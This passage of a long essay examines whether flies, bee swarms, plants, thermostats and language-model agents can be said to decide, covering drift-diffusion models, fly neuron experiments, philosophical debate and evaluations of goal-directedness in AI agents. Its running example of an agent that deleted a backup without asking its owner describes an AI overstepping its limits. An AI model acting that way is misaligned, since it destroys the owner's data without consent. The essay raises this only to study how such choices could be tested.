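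The bacterium has no light receptors and sets this clock through chemical changes that follow when photosynthesis stops. In constant light, its descendants kept switching genes in a daily rhythm for two weeks, the longest anyone measured. So a control mechanism can use an internal stand-in for the time of day without neurons. This refutes one argument for requiring a nervous system, though keeping time is much simpler than modelling the consequences of an action.

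### Adding up evidence

A bacterium that keeps swimming when it should have tumbled loses little, because it soon gets another chance to tumble. An animal that has to commit to a choice does better to wait until it has enough information. Evidence accumulation means adding up successive pieces of information until the total reaches a threshold. The drift-diffusion model is the standard mathematical description of this process.

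The model follows a single quantity, x, which is the balance of evidence between two options. It starts at zero and changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW.

Here v, the drift, is how strongly the evidence favours the correct option on average, and s is the amount of noise. The term dW stands for a random jolt at each instant, of the kind that makes a speck of dust wander in water. The system chooses the correct option if x reaches an upper bound at +a before it reaches a lower bound at −a, and the wrong one if the lower bound comes first. The probability of a correct choice is

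1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²)),

and the mean time taken to reach either bound is

(a/v) tanh(va/s²).

With a and s both set to 1, a drift of 0.5 gives the correct answer 73 per cent of the time, after an average of 0.92 units of time. Doubling the drift to 1, an easier problem, raises accuracy to 88 per cent and cuts the average time to 0.76. Harder choices should therefore be slower and less accurate. The bounds set how cautious the system is, separately from the quality of the evidence. Moving them out to 2 would also raise accuracy on the harder problem to 88 per cent, but the average time would rise to 3.05 units.

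### From slow choices to the cells behind them

The time fruit flies take to choose was the first sign that they accumulate evidence. The University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014) describes how DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour. They then put each fly in a narrow chamber with that concentration coming from one end and a different one from the other. When the concentrations were very different, flies chose quickly and almost always correctly. When they were similar, flies took much longer and made more mistakes, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Flies with a mutation in a gene called *FoxP* were even slower on the hard choices, and the researchers traced the gene's effect to a cluster of around 200 neurons.

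Slowness on hard choices doesn't prove that a fly accumulates evidence. The fly could instead sample the odour repeatedly, forget each sample at once, and turn when a single sample is very clear. Clear samples are rarer when the concentrations are similar, so this fly would also be slow on hard choices.

In *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018) tested whether neurons in the fly's brain add up their inputs. They recorded the voltage of single neurons in the cluster, which they put at about 160 cells. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. When the researchers stimulated the nerve from the antenna, the voltage in these cells climbed in steps, and it took between 4 and 30 inputs to raise it by the roughly 8 millivolts needed to reach the threshold. Inputs up to a tenth of a second apart could still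 add up. In a neighbouring type of cell, one or two inputs were enough, so those cells had little to accumulate.

Groschner and colleagues then compared these recordings with the flies' behaviour. In the behavioural test, flies had learned to avoid 20 parts per million of the odour and had to tell it from a weaker concentration of between 2 and 18. Reaction time was measured as the time a fly spent in a zone 7 millimetres wide where the two air streams met. Flies spent about 1.3 seconds of that time on things other than deciding, mostly walking. After the researchers subtracted this, the average time the cells took to fire matched the average time the flies took to decide, at every level of difficulty. Some of the cells responded to a rise in concentration and others to a fall, which suggests a race between two groups of cells, where whichever group wins determines whether the fly turns back.

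The mutants were slower than normal flies but no less accurate. A weaker drift alone can't explain this, because it would also lower accuracy. But accuracy depends on the ratio of drift to noise variance, v/s², so if both fall by half, accuracy stays the same and the decision time doubles. In the worked example, halving both from 1 leaves accuracy at 88 per cent and raises the time from 0.76 to 1.52. From the mutants' behaviour, Groschner and colleagues estimated that their drift was 0.53 times the normal value. The voltage recordings gave a variance 0.52 times the normal one. These numbers came from different flies and instruments, and without the model there would be no reason to expect them to agree.

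The mutant flies were slow to decide because some of their cells had too many of a channel that lets potassium out and damps the cell's voltage. *FoxP* normally limits the number of these channels, and with too many, inputs faded before they could add up. When the researchers disabled the channel in these cells alone, mutant flies chose at normal speed. Adding extra channels to the same cells in normal flies made those flies as slow as the mutants, but adding them to the neighbouring cell type did not.

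### A push in the middle of a choice

All this makes a good case that the cells matter, but the researchers recorded from flies fixed in wax, which weren't choosing anything at the time. The genetic changes also lasted long enough that they could have had side effects. Groschner and colleagues wrote that a stronger test would need a way to disturb the voltage while a fly was deciding.

In *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023) put a light-sensitive channel in the input branches of flies' evidence-accumulating neurons, so that red light would raise the cells' voltage slightly. A camera tracked each fly, and a lamp flashed once for 25 milliseconds when the fly entered the decision zone. In separate recordings, a flash of this kind raised the voltage by 1 to 4 millivolts, roughly the effect of up to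 three odour inputs and well short of what makes a cell fire. The researchers alternated rounds with and without the flash.

The flash made flies choose sooner, mostly on the hardest choices and hardly at all on easy ones. On the hardest choices, it also seemed to make flies slightly less accurate. Light had no such effect on flies without the channel, or on flies that had it in the neighbouring cell type, so the flies weren't just reacting to seeing a flash. With a version of the channel that produced a much larger voltage change, bright light made flies choose far faster and cut their best accuracy from 97 to 87 per cent.

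Statistical comparison of the models favoured accumulation over waiting for one clear sample. It also favoured the explanation that the flash lowered the bound rather than strengthened the evidence. The equations show why a lower bound fits, since it affects hard decisions more than easy ones. Moving the bound from 1 to 0.8 shortens a hard decision, with a drift of 0.5, by 0.32 units of time and reduces accuracy by about four percentage points. For an easy decision, with a drift of 3, the reductions are only 0.07 units and less than one percentage point. The effect of the flash also lasted until the fly chose, long after the light had gone off, as expected if the cells store a running total.

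Wong and colleagues asked whether the cells' activity "dictates the organism's decisions or merely echoes them". Recordings alone can't answer this, because a cell that received a copy of a decision made elsewhere would correlate with the choice just as well. It might even do so from the start, if the cell and the choice both depended on the same odour signal. In this experiment, a lamp changed the cells' voltage, and the lamp had no connection with the odour or with anything else in the fly's brain. If changing the voltage changes the choice, the voltage is part of what produces the choice. For the same reason, steering a language model is more informative than reading it with a probe.

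The light in this experiment changed how soon flies chose and how often they were right, but it couldn't push them towards one particular side because it reached both the cells that respond to rising odour and those that respond to falling odour. It reached both because which cells belong to each group varies from fly to fly. The experiment also doesn't rule out that other cells accumulate evidence. The researchers knew which experimental group each fly was in, although software measured how long the flies took to choose.

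Filling an accumulator is not the same thing as making a decision. Ladd and Simpson (2025), in *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, covered male flies in dust, starved them, or did both, and then gave them food, a female, or both. Flies usually groomed first, but a hungry enough fly would eat and a fly with a suitable female would court. They switched between activities in short bouts instead of finishing one before starting another.

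The plant experiments lacked this test of internal state. Ladd and Simpson also switched various sets of neurons on or off, looking for a set that would disturb every kind of choice, but didn't find one. Although they tested only a selection of candidates, the result is a reason to be wary of looking for a decision centre. The neurons that a fly uses to choose between odours may have little to do with whether it eats or washes.

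### A swarm with nobody in charge

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and up to 10,000 bees hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described in American Scientist in 2006 how the scouts choose one. A scout that has found a site returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance. The angle of each waggle run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. The better the site, the more circuits of the dance she performs, and for a first-rate site she may perform a hundred or more. Her dancing sends more scouts to look at the site, and some of them return and dance for it too.

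Swarms choose well by this method. On an almost treeless island off Maine, Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms five nest boxes, a good one of 40 litres and four mediocre ones of 15 litres. The swarm picked the good box in four trials out of five. Scouts never found that box first, so the swarms weren't simply taking the first site their scouts found.

What makes this remarkable is how little any one bee knows. As *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* points out, most bees in the swarm visit no site at all, and most scouts visit only one. A scout who has seen one box can't compare it with another. The comparison takes place in the numbers of scouts, which grow faster at better sites. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of this. If xᵢ is the share of bees committed to site i and xᵤ is the share not committed to any, then

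dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ.

The first term covers bees that discover the site on their own, and the second covers those that lose interest. The third covers recruitment by dancing, which depends on how many bees are already committed to the site and how many are uncommitted. The last covers stop signals, which committed scouts give to bees dancing for a rival site and which can make those bees give up. Suppose two sites each have 10 per cent of the bees, the other 80 per cent are uncommitted, and recruitment to the better site is twice as strong (ρ = 2 against ρ = 1). Dancing then brings in new supporters at a rate of 0.16 for the better site and 0.08 for the other. The gap widens because new recruits also recruit others, and the stop signals help widen it further.

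Seeley and colleagues concluded that a bee swarm takes off in response to a quorum, a sufficient number of scouts at one site, rather than a consensus among the dancers. Observers had long noticed that nearly all the dancers were advertising the same site by the time a swarm took off, which had suggested that the bees waited for a consensus. To test this, the researchers gave swarms two equally excellent boxes in different directions. The swarms regularly took off while scouts were still dancing hard for both. Before each departure, 15 or more scouts were in view at one of the boxes, which meant that about 150 were visiting it in all.

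To test this, they gave each of four swarms one good box in one trial and five identical good boxes, side by side, in another. With five boxes, the scouts spread out over the entrances and no box became crowded. The swarms took an average of 196 minutes to leave when they had one box and 442 minutes when they had five. How scouts sense a quorum was still unknown when the researchers wrote. But the experiment, much like the flash of light for the fly, changed the quantity that is supposed to reach a threshold and left the options as good as before.

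The swarm has every element of Bechtel and Bich's account. Scouts measure, the strength of their dancing applies a norm, and the quorum makes the selection, but the information never all comes together in one place. Bechtel and Bich call this kind of organisation heterarchy. Several controllers act on the same mechanism and none is in overall charge, unlike in a hierarchy such as an army, where each controller answers to one above it, up to a general. They think heterarchy is normal in living things because evolution works like a programmer who patches old code. A new controller that affects only a few parts is less likely to do damage than a redesign from the top. The lack of a central decider is therefore a poor reason to deny that a system decides, since the same objection would count against most organisms.

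### Which level decided

Heterarchy makes it harder to say what made the decision. Biologists use the word "decide" at every level. In the account of chemotaxis in *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction*, proteins inside the bacterium "decide what kind of response will occur", while other biologists say that the bacterium decides. In the fly, the candidates include a single neuron, the cluster of 160, the brain and the whole animal. In the swarm, they include each scout and the swarm itself, which Seeley and Buhrman treat as a "supraorganismal entity".

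Bechtel and Bich accept decisions at all these levels, with the lower-level ones made on behalf of the organism. Severs and Wang instead use autonomy as the test. They argue that a cell inside a larger organism may respond adaptively, but only within limits set by the whole, and that it lacks the autonomy of a bacterium living on its own. By that test the fly decides and its neurons don't, which matches ordinary usage. The test works less well for bees, because a scout seems autonomous enough when she flies, inspects and dances by herself, but she doesn't choose the swarm's home.

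It is more useful to ask at which level the alternatives are compared. No scout compares the nest sites, so the choice of site belongs to the swarm, although each scout decides how long to dance. A neuron in the fly adds up evidence for only one answer, so the choice of which way to turn belongs at least to the two groups of neurons and whatever registers which group fires first. Applying the same approach to the agent that deleted the backup would mean finding out whether the model or the program around it compared deleting with asking.

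A swarm and its individual scouts can also reach decisions at different times. Once there is a quorum at one nest box, scouts return from it and press against the resting bees while making a high-pitched piping signal. Bees throughout the cluster then shiver their flight muscles to warm them to about 35°C. This preparation for flight usually takes an hour or more, and for part of that time some scouts are still dancing for a different site.

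## Whether "decides" is meant literally of a fly or a plant

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks biologists mean it literally when they write that a fly or a plant decides. On her view, which she calls literalism, "decide" refers to the same capacity whether the subject is a person, a fly or a plant. This is a claim about what the word means, and Figdor allows in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the biologists' sentences may all be false. If flies turned out to lack the capacity, "the fly decided" would be a factual mistake rather than a failed figure of speech. She compares deciding to seeing. People learned what seeing is from their own case, but a mantis shrimp really sees, even though its visual system differs from ours.

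García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, sets out three rival readings of sentences that say a fly or a plant "decides". On the nonsense view, such sentences break the rules for using the verb, since only a whole animal can decide anything. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker take this view of neuroscientists' talk about neurons. Figdor replies that a whole and its parts can do the same thing, using the philosopher Elliott Sober's example that a planet and the atomic nuclei inside it both rotate. On the metaphor view, "decide" keeps its ordinary meaning but biologists use it figuratively. On the technical view, it has a separate literal sense for flies, much as "charge" means one thing for electrons and another for cavalry.

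In an earlier paper, *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) gives a linguistic reason to start from the literal reading. Figdor points out that some verbs fit only certain subjects. Dancers pirouette, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, whereas planets and dancers rotate in the same sense. Verbs as specific as "pirouette" tend to be rare. If "decide" and "prefer" literally fitted only humans, they should be rare too, and Figdor finds that they aren't. This is a fair reason to read biologists literally, but it can't show that flies do whatever "decide" refers to.

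### The argument from a shared model

For that, Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, relies on two kinds of analogy. A qualitative analogy rests on a resemblance, as when physicists pictured the atom as a miniature solar system. A quantitative analogy rests on a mathematical model that fits both cases. Her example is the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

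dx/dt = αx − βxy and dy/dt = δxy − γy.

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, βxy stands for the prey that predators eat, and δxy for the resulting growth in predators. Modellers have applied these equations to sharks and cod, foxes and rabbits, and jobs and wages. Such a model has a structure (the equations) and a construal (what the modeller takes the symbols to stand for). Modellers choose the construal, but not whether new data will fit the structure. Figdor therefore thinks a good fit is more objective evidence than an observer's impression that a plant's behaviour looks like ours.

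Her main case is the drift-diffusion model. Psychologists developed it from data on people, such as undergraduates who press a key to say whether two stimuli match, and it later fitted flies choosing between odours. To draw a conclusion from this, she adapts a traditional argument for believing that other people have minds. For someone called Ann, it goes roughly like this:

1. Decision-making processes cause Ann's choices.
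2. Scientists have a quantitative model of those processes, and it fits other individuals' choices as well as hers.
3. Either the model describes the same thing in the others, or Ann is unique and it describes something else in them.
4. The first possibility is the better explanation, because it covers every case.
5. So the others probably have decision-making processes too.

Figdor extends the original argument about other people to include fruit flies, and argues that anyone who accepts it for people needs a good reason to reject it for flies.

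Literalism is only a view about what "the fly decided" means, so the conclusion that the sentence is probably true goes beyond it. The choice in the third step also leaves out the possibility that Ann isn't unique but the model still describes something different in flies. People and monkeys might all make decisions while flies do something else that fits the same equations.

### Traffic is not a liquid

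Figdor's own example of jobs and wages shows how this can happen. The equations are the same as for sharks, but βxy stands for employment lost when wages are high instead of prey eaten. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, makes the same kind of objection with traffic. Engineers can predict the flow of cars with equations from fluid dynamics, because flow varies with density in a similar way, yet nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Drayson adds that psychologists already assumed that people make decisions and built the drift-diffusion model to describe how, so the model wasn't their evidence for that assumption.

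Drayson also argues that a fly does not make decisions according to other models. In one, a person formulates a problem, identifies a goal, retrieves options from long-term memory, picks a rule and applies it. Others describe activity in a particular region of the cortex. A fly lacks the reasoning skills or brain structures these models require. Figdor's book dismisses such standards as modelled on "an ideal hyperrational, baroquely complicated human cognizer". Drayson answers that the drift-diffusion model also began with humans, so there is no more reason to think it free of human bias.

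That answer is fair, but the other models are weaker evidence against the fly making decisions than Drayson suggests. An undergraduate who presses a key to say that two pictures match hardly needs to retrieve options from long-term memory either, and psychologists still call it a decision. Drayson also discusses only the 2014 behavioural experiment on flies. By 2018 Groschner and colleagues had found cells in the fly's brain whose voltage adds up odour inputs, and Wong and colleagues later changed flies' choices by slightly altering that voltage. There is no comparable physical evidence that traffic contains water, even though models of water flow can describe it.

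Figdor also claims that "decide" is changing its meaning as biologists extend it. Drayson replies that discovering that more things decide wouldn't require a new concept. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, have long allowed that octopuses or Martians could share ours. An example from Figdor's later work supports Drayson. In *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, Figdor (2024) recounts that biologists once thought only humans go through menopause, but then found it in killer whales and pilot whales. That discovery didn't require changing the meaning of "menopause".

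### Assuming what the argument should prove

García Rodríguez objects to the fourth step, which favours the simpler explanation. He imagines a world where humans live among automata that look and behave exactly like them, until only one human is left. The survivor concludes that the others probably have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, but they don't. Simplicity can help someone work out what another person is thinking, once it is clear that the other person thinks. Similarly, the drift-diffusion model can help show which processes make up a fly's decision, once it is clear that flies make decisions. Figdor acknowledges in her book that the 2014 study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions".

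Figdor answered in *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (2020). According to García Rodríguez's *Reply to Figdor* (2020), she says that her case rests mainly on scientific practice, and that the argument about other minds plays only a supporting role. Scientists who extend a model of decisions to flies treat the flies as deciding, and nobody can blame them for not proving it first. García Rodríguez agrees that the scientists have done nothing wrong. But a philosopher who asks whether they are right to treat flies as deciders can't answer by pointing out that they do.

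This seems a good objection to the argument as Figdor states it. It doesn't show that flies don't decide, and García Rodríguez doesn't think it does. He suggests that deciding may have no single essence. Cucumbers aren't sweet and nobody serves them for dessert, but they are fruit because they share enough other features with apples. Similarly, flies could be untypical deciders without being lesser ones. *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), another commentary on Figdor's book, rejects the assumption that an entity has either the full set of psychological properties or none, which would allow a fly to decide without feeling anything.

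Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most of these uses only extend senses the words already had, possibly behaviourist ones. For instance, someone who sees a dog hesitate at a fork in a path and then go left may say that it decided to go left, and mean only that it stopped wavering. If biologists mean no more than this, they can be speaking literally without attributing a judge's mental processes to a fly.

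Figdor had already criticised a similar view. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she asks for a principled reason to read "decides" as a description of behaviour in flies but of an inner process in people. In her terms, the choice is behaviourism "across the board or not". That is a good question for anyone who uses the behavioural sense for some species and the inner sense for others, but it has less force against Machery if the behavioural sense already applies to people too. For example, a waiter who says that table six has finally decided may mean only that the diners are ready to order.

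### A speck of dust and a thermostat

A good fit to the drift-diffusion equation proves little, because a speck of dust in water can fit it too. If the speck is released midway between two sheets of sticky mesh, a gentle current through the meshes carries it one way while collisions with water molecules jostle it at random. The current is the drift and the meshes are the bounds, so the same formulas for accuracy and time apply. A stronger current brings the speck to the downstream mesh sooner and more often. With the meshes further apart, the speck takes longer to reach one but is more likely to reach the downstream one, which is greater accuracy in the formulas.

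The model fits the speck's motion perfectly, yet the speck decides nothing. By Drayson's account, Figdor considers a similar case in her book. Figdor allows that if the model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but she says scientists would have legitimate reasons to deny it. Drayson asks why they couldn't have such reasons about flies. The speck is also a problem for García Rodríguez's alternative. He includes fitting a mathematical model among the features that can qualify a process as cognitive, and says that no particular feature is necessary. Unless he requires a minimum number of features, the speck's motion would count as cognitive.

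When a fly's cells reach their threshold, the fly turns or carries on, whereas the speck reaching one mesh or the other doesn't switch anything on. The fly can also make an error. If it walks into the odour it has learned to avoid, it is wrong by a standard set by its own training, while neither mesh is the wrong one for the speck. Carrying information isn't what distinguishes the fly, since the speck's position carries some information about the current. A shared model is evidence of a decision only if the quantity that crosses the threshold also controls what the system does next, and if some norm makes one outcome better than another.

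A thermostat can meet both conditions. Suppose one controls a heater and a cooler. It takes noisy readings, adds up how far each is above or below the set point, and starts the heater when the total reaches one bound or the cooler when it reaches the other. It will choose the heater quickly and almost always in a freezing room, but it will choose slowly and sometimes wrongly near the set point, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. An engineer could change the outcome by nudging the running total halfway through, much as the lamp did with the flies. This device accumulates evidence, selects between two options and ranks them by a norm. To say that the fly decides but the thermostat doesn't, one needs a further condition, such as Bechtel and Bich's requirement that the norm serve the system's own survival.

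Figdor's more recent *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2023) suggests that the answer depends on the purpose of the classification. She describes three schemes and considers all of them valid bases for research. The human scheme takes people as the standard. The cybernetic scheme covers any feedback control system that processes information, whatever it is made of, which would exclude the speck but include the thermostat. The phylogenetic scheme treats cognitive abilities as biologists treat other evolved traits. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine are the same kind of tooth because of where they sit in the jaw and how they develop, though they look and work very differently. Biologists could define deciding in the same way, by comparing many species and working out which features matter. This would give "the same capacity" a clearer meaning for flies and people than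 a shared equation does, but it would not apply to thermostats, which didn't evolve.

### Whether deciding requires representations

Another possible condition is that the system must represent something. A representation is an internal state that stands for something else, as a mental map stands for a town. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa hold that cognition is computation over representations whose content is "non-derived", meaning that it doesn't depend on somebody else's interpretation. The numbers on a thermostat's dial fail this test, because they mean temperatures only to the people who read them. Adams argues that "decision-making" in a plant must refer to something different from decision-making in a person, because a different process produces it. As Lee explains in *What is cognitive about ‘plant cognition’?*, this challenge doesn't deny that plants do impressive things.

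Requiring representation isn't arbitrary, because theories based on it have been successful in explaining human and animal minds. Aizawa adds that the requirement keeps cognition separate from the behaviour it is supposed to cause. If deciding were just responding flexibly, "it responded flexibly because it decided to" would explain nothing.

Some defenders of plant cognition reply by rejecting the theory. Enactivists, for example, hold that cognition doesn't have to involve representations. Lee expects that dispute to end in stalemate and proposes a piecemeal approach, which asks which features of cognition plants have, to what degree, and by what mechanism. In the Venus flytrap, for example, a touch on one of the leaf's trigger hairs makes the plant store an electrical charge for up to twenty seconds. If a second touch comes soon enough, the charge reaches a threshold and the trap shuts.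 Needing two touches probably keeps the plant from closing on prey too small to be worth the effort. Experimenters can measure how long the charge lasts and compare it with the signals in animals' nerves, even while philosophers disagree about whether it represents the first touch. The results for plants are uneven. Mimosa plants stopped folding their leaves after several harmless 15-centimetre drops, but a report that peas can learn to associate two stimuli has been difficult to replicate.

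The piecemeal approach is a sensible way to do research, though it postpones the question of whether the plant decides. The working definition doesn't require representations, since a norm can be built into a structure, but representations seem to matter more for some choices than for others. A fly with two odours in front of it can choose between them using a running total. Someone choosing between deleting a backup and asking its owner has to compare outcomes that haven't happened yet, and so needs some way to represent them.

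### What as-if talk commits a speaker to

A speaker can avoid most of these disputes by claiming only that the fly behaves as if it decides. Evolutionary biologists often talk this way. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of biologists explaining why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the rats know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha asks whether such statements are objectively true, a human prejudice that science should drop, or useful despite not being literally true. A biologist who takes the last view is claiming that natural selection has left rats doing what a rational agent would do to avoid wasting resources, which doesn't require the rats to have any such thoughts.

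The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a general method for predicting what a system will do. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Figdor points out that the stance applies to people and flies in the same way, so it can't show that people really decide while flies only seem to. Dennett does call the human cases "home" and the rest derivative, but that ranking needs a separate argument.

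Even someone who says only that a pea plant gambles as if it were a hungry animal has to say what the options are and what counts as doing well. They must also expect the plant to switch pots when the soil gets poorer, and if it doesn't, the description is wrong. The description should also help us predict something that a simpler explanation doesn't. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that a goal-directed system reaches its goal from different starting points and keeps to it despite disturbances. A marble in a bowl does both, so Nagel had to add another condition to exclude it, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure". Saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom adds nothing, because we can already predict everything it will do from gravity.

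As-if talk stops being useful when a system's mechanism produces behavior that doesn't serve its supposed goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the day in response to light. According to Okasha, the benefit is probably something correlated with light levels, such as avoiding predators. A biologist who treats plankton as trying to avoid predators will predict their movements well in a lake, but not in a predator-free tank with a lamp over it, where they will still respond to the light.

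Describing behavior in psychological terms can also suggest the wrong inner cause. *FoxP* mutant flies were slow because their cells were losing input, but an observer might well have called them cautious. If they had been slow because they were waiting for more input, they would also have been more accurate than normal flies, and they weren't.

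## Whether language model agents behave as if they choose

Saying that a system behaves as if it chooses means predicting that it would act differently if its actions had different results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this prediction into a formal test by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for acting, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it reduces the flow as a valve would, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

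### A mouse on ice

In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it stepped towards with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A step to the right therefore gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70,

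and a step to the left gets it with probability 0.30.

The mouse's step, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, which take a value each time the mouse goes on the ice. Each one has a mechanism variable, the rule that sets its value. The rule for the position is p, the rule for the cheese is q, and the rule for the step is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes p or q, lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and checks whether its policy changes too.

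If the cheese is usually on the left (q = 0.1), the two probabilities swap and the mouse should step left, but a reflex to step towards cheese would produce the same result. It is more informative to keep the cheese usually on the right, as before, and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side (p = 0.25). A step to the right then succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse should step left, away from the cheese. A dodder seedling, which grows towards the scent of tomato, would presumably fail an equivalent test.

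Two further interventions identify what the mouse decided and why. In the first, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it steps. If the step was a decision, the policy should stop responding to the location of the cheese, because nothing now depends on the step. In the second, the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it stands. Its policy should then stop responding to the ice, since its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The method can therefore label the step as a decision and the cheese as its goal without assuming either in advance. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that an informed agent always takes its best option. This is unrealistic for a mouse or a language model, so in practice an experimenter would look for a change in how likely each action is.

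Whether a thermostat passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency depends on what one counts as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold, so they don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), because the training process adapts to the consequences of actions and the finished program doesn't. *E. coli* seems to belong in this group too, because a cell with its steering reversed couldn't correct itself, though its descendants might evolve a correction. Bechtel and Bich distinguish the bacterium from the thermostat, but this test puts both in the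 same group.

Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters too before people use it. But Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a person in words that an action now has different consequences, and an evaluator can do the same with a language model. The evaluator could tell the disk agent, for instance, that deleted files now stay in a recycling bin for thirty days, or that deleting them no longer frees space. An agent that chooses between deleting and asking should delete more often in the first case and hardly ever in the second.

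The result also depends on which variables the evaluator includes. If the real decision is missing, the method instead labels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision. An evaluator who recorded events on the server but not the model's output might therefore label the removal of the directory as the decision. To find out whether the model or the program around it chose, the evaluator has to include variables for both.

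### Goals and habits

Psychologists who study animal learning have an older test with a similar purpose, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar water. The experimenters then take the rat away from the lever and make the sugar water unattractive, either by letting the rat drink its fill or by making it ill after drinking. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count its presses. If it presses less than a rat that still likes sugar water, it must be using what it knows about the outcome, because it has had no chance to learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses as much, it is acting from habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the same distinction between habitual behaviour, which is relatively insensitive to the value of a goal, and actions selected for their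 outcomes.

In a version for the disk agent, the agent might spend fifty jobs deleting old logs to free disk space and compressing images to reduce the company's bandwidth bill. Then a document that it reads for some other purpose mentions that disk space is now free and unlimited. The agent passes if it stops deleting logs but continues to compress images, which rules out that it is simply doing less of everything. The document mustn't tell it to stop deleting, because then the agent might only be obeying an instruction. The evaluator should also run the test with and without the record of the fifty jobs in the agent's input. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so an agent might keep deleting because of the record rather than anything it learned in training.

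Nobody appears to have published this test on a language model agent. The closest experiment is in Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes drawn in text, one step at a time. In one maze, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door to the goal, and it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong steps were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

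The fall from 100 to 17 per cent suggests that the agent's behaviour depended heavily on whether the key was useful, so most of it looks goal-directed. The remaining 17 per cent is not clearly a habit like the rat's, because the agent never practised fetching keys during the experiment. It may come from the many stories and games in the training data in which a key is worth having. The researchers also changed the layout of the maze, which the agent could see, rather than the value of an outcome it had learned to pursue.

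An agent can also fail a test like this because it isn't capable enough. GPT-OSS-20B chose the best step less often as mazes became larger and had more walls, but this doesn't mean it was pursuing the goal any less. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate capability from goal-directedness by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. According to Arghal and colleagues, the paper found that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance and generalises across tasks.

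*Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which agents manage share portfolios and their assigned goal, such as making profits or reducing emissions, changes during a run. When agents had drifted from their assigned goal after a switch, and nothing else was pushing them towards the other goal, they almost always stated a mixture of the two at the end. This suggests that an earlier goal can still influence an agent after the switch, although the goal an agent states may not be the one it was pursuing.

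### Changed rules, uncertainty and risk

An agent may also have to learn from experience that its actions have new consequences. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of three psychological tests given to 360 people, 120 per test, and to five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In every round, the prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results. The researchers reworded the tests and changed the payoffs in case the models had memorised the originals.

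In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match items to cards by colour, shape or number and learn only whether each match was correct. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice, so a choice that used to earn points may now earn none. Over 64 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people, and the other four models did better. This comes close to meeting Kenton and colleagues' criterion, because the models changed their choices when the same action began to have a different result, without being retrained.

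The four better models made more perseverative errors, in which a player keeps applying the old rule, than other errors. People showed the opposite pattern. The models' pattern is no evidence that they were stuck in a habit, because perfect play also produces about two perseverative errors for every other error. Even a perfect player has to make one perseverative error after each rule change, because only that error reveals the change. The player then has two rules left to try and will pick the wrong one about half the time.

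The Iowa Gambling Task tests choice under uncertainty. Players draw from four decks for 80 rounds without knowing the payoffs. Two decks pay more at first but leave players worse off in the long run because of heavy penalties. All five models chose the two better decks more often than people did. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which have the same average payoff. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured the one with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the other.

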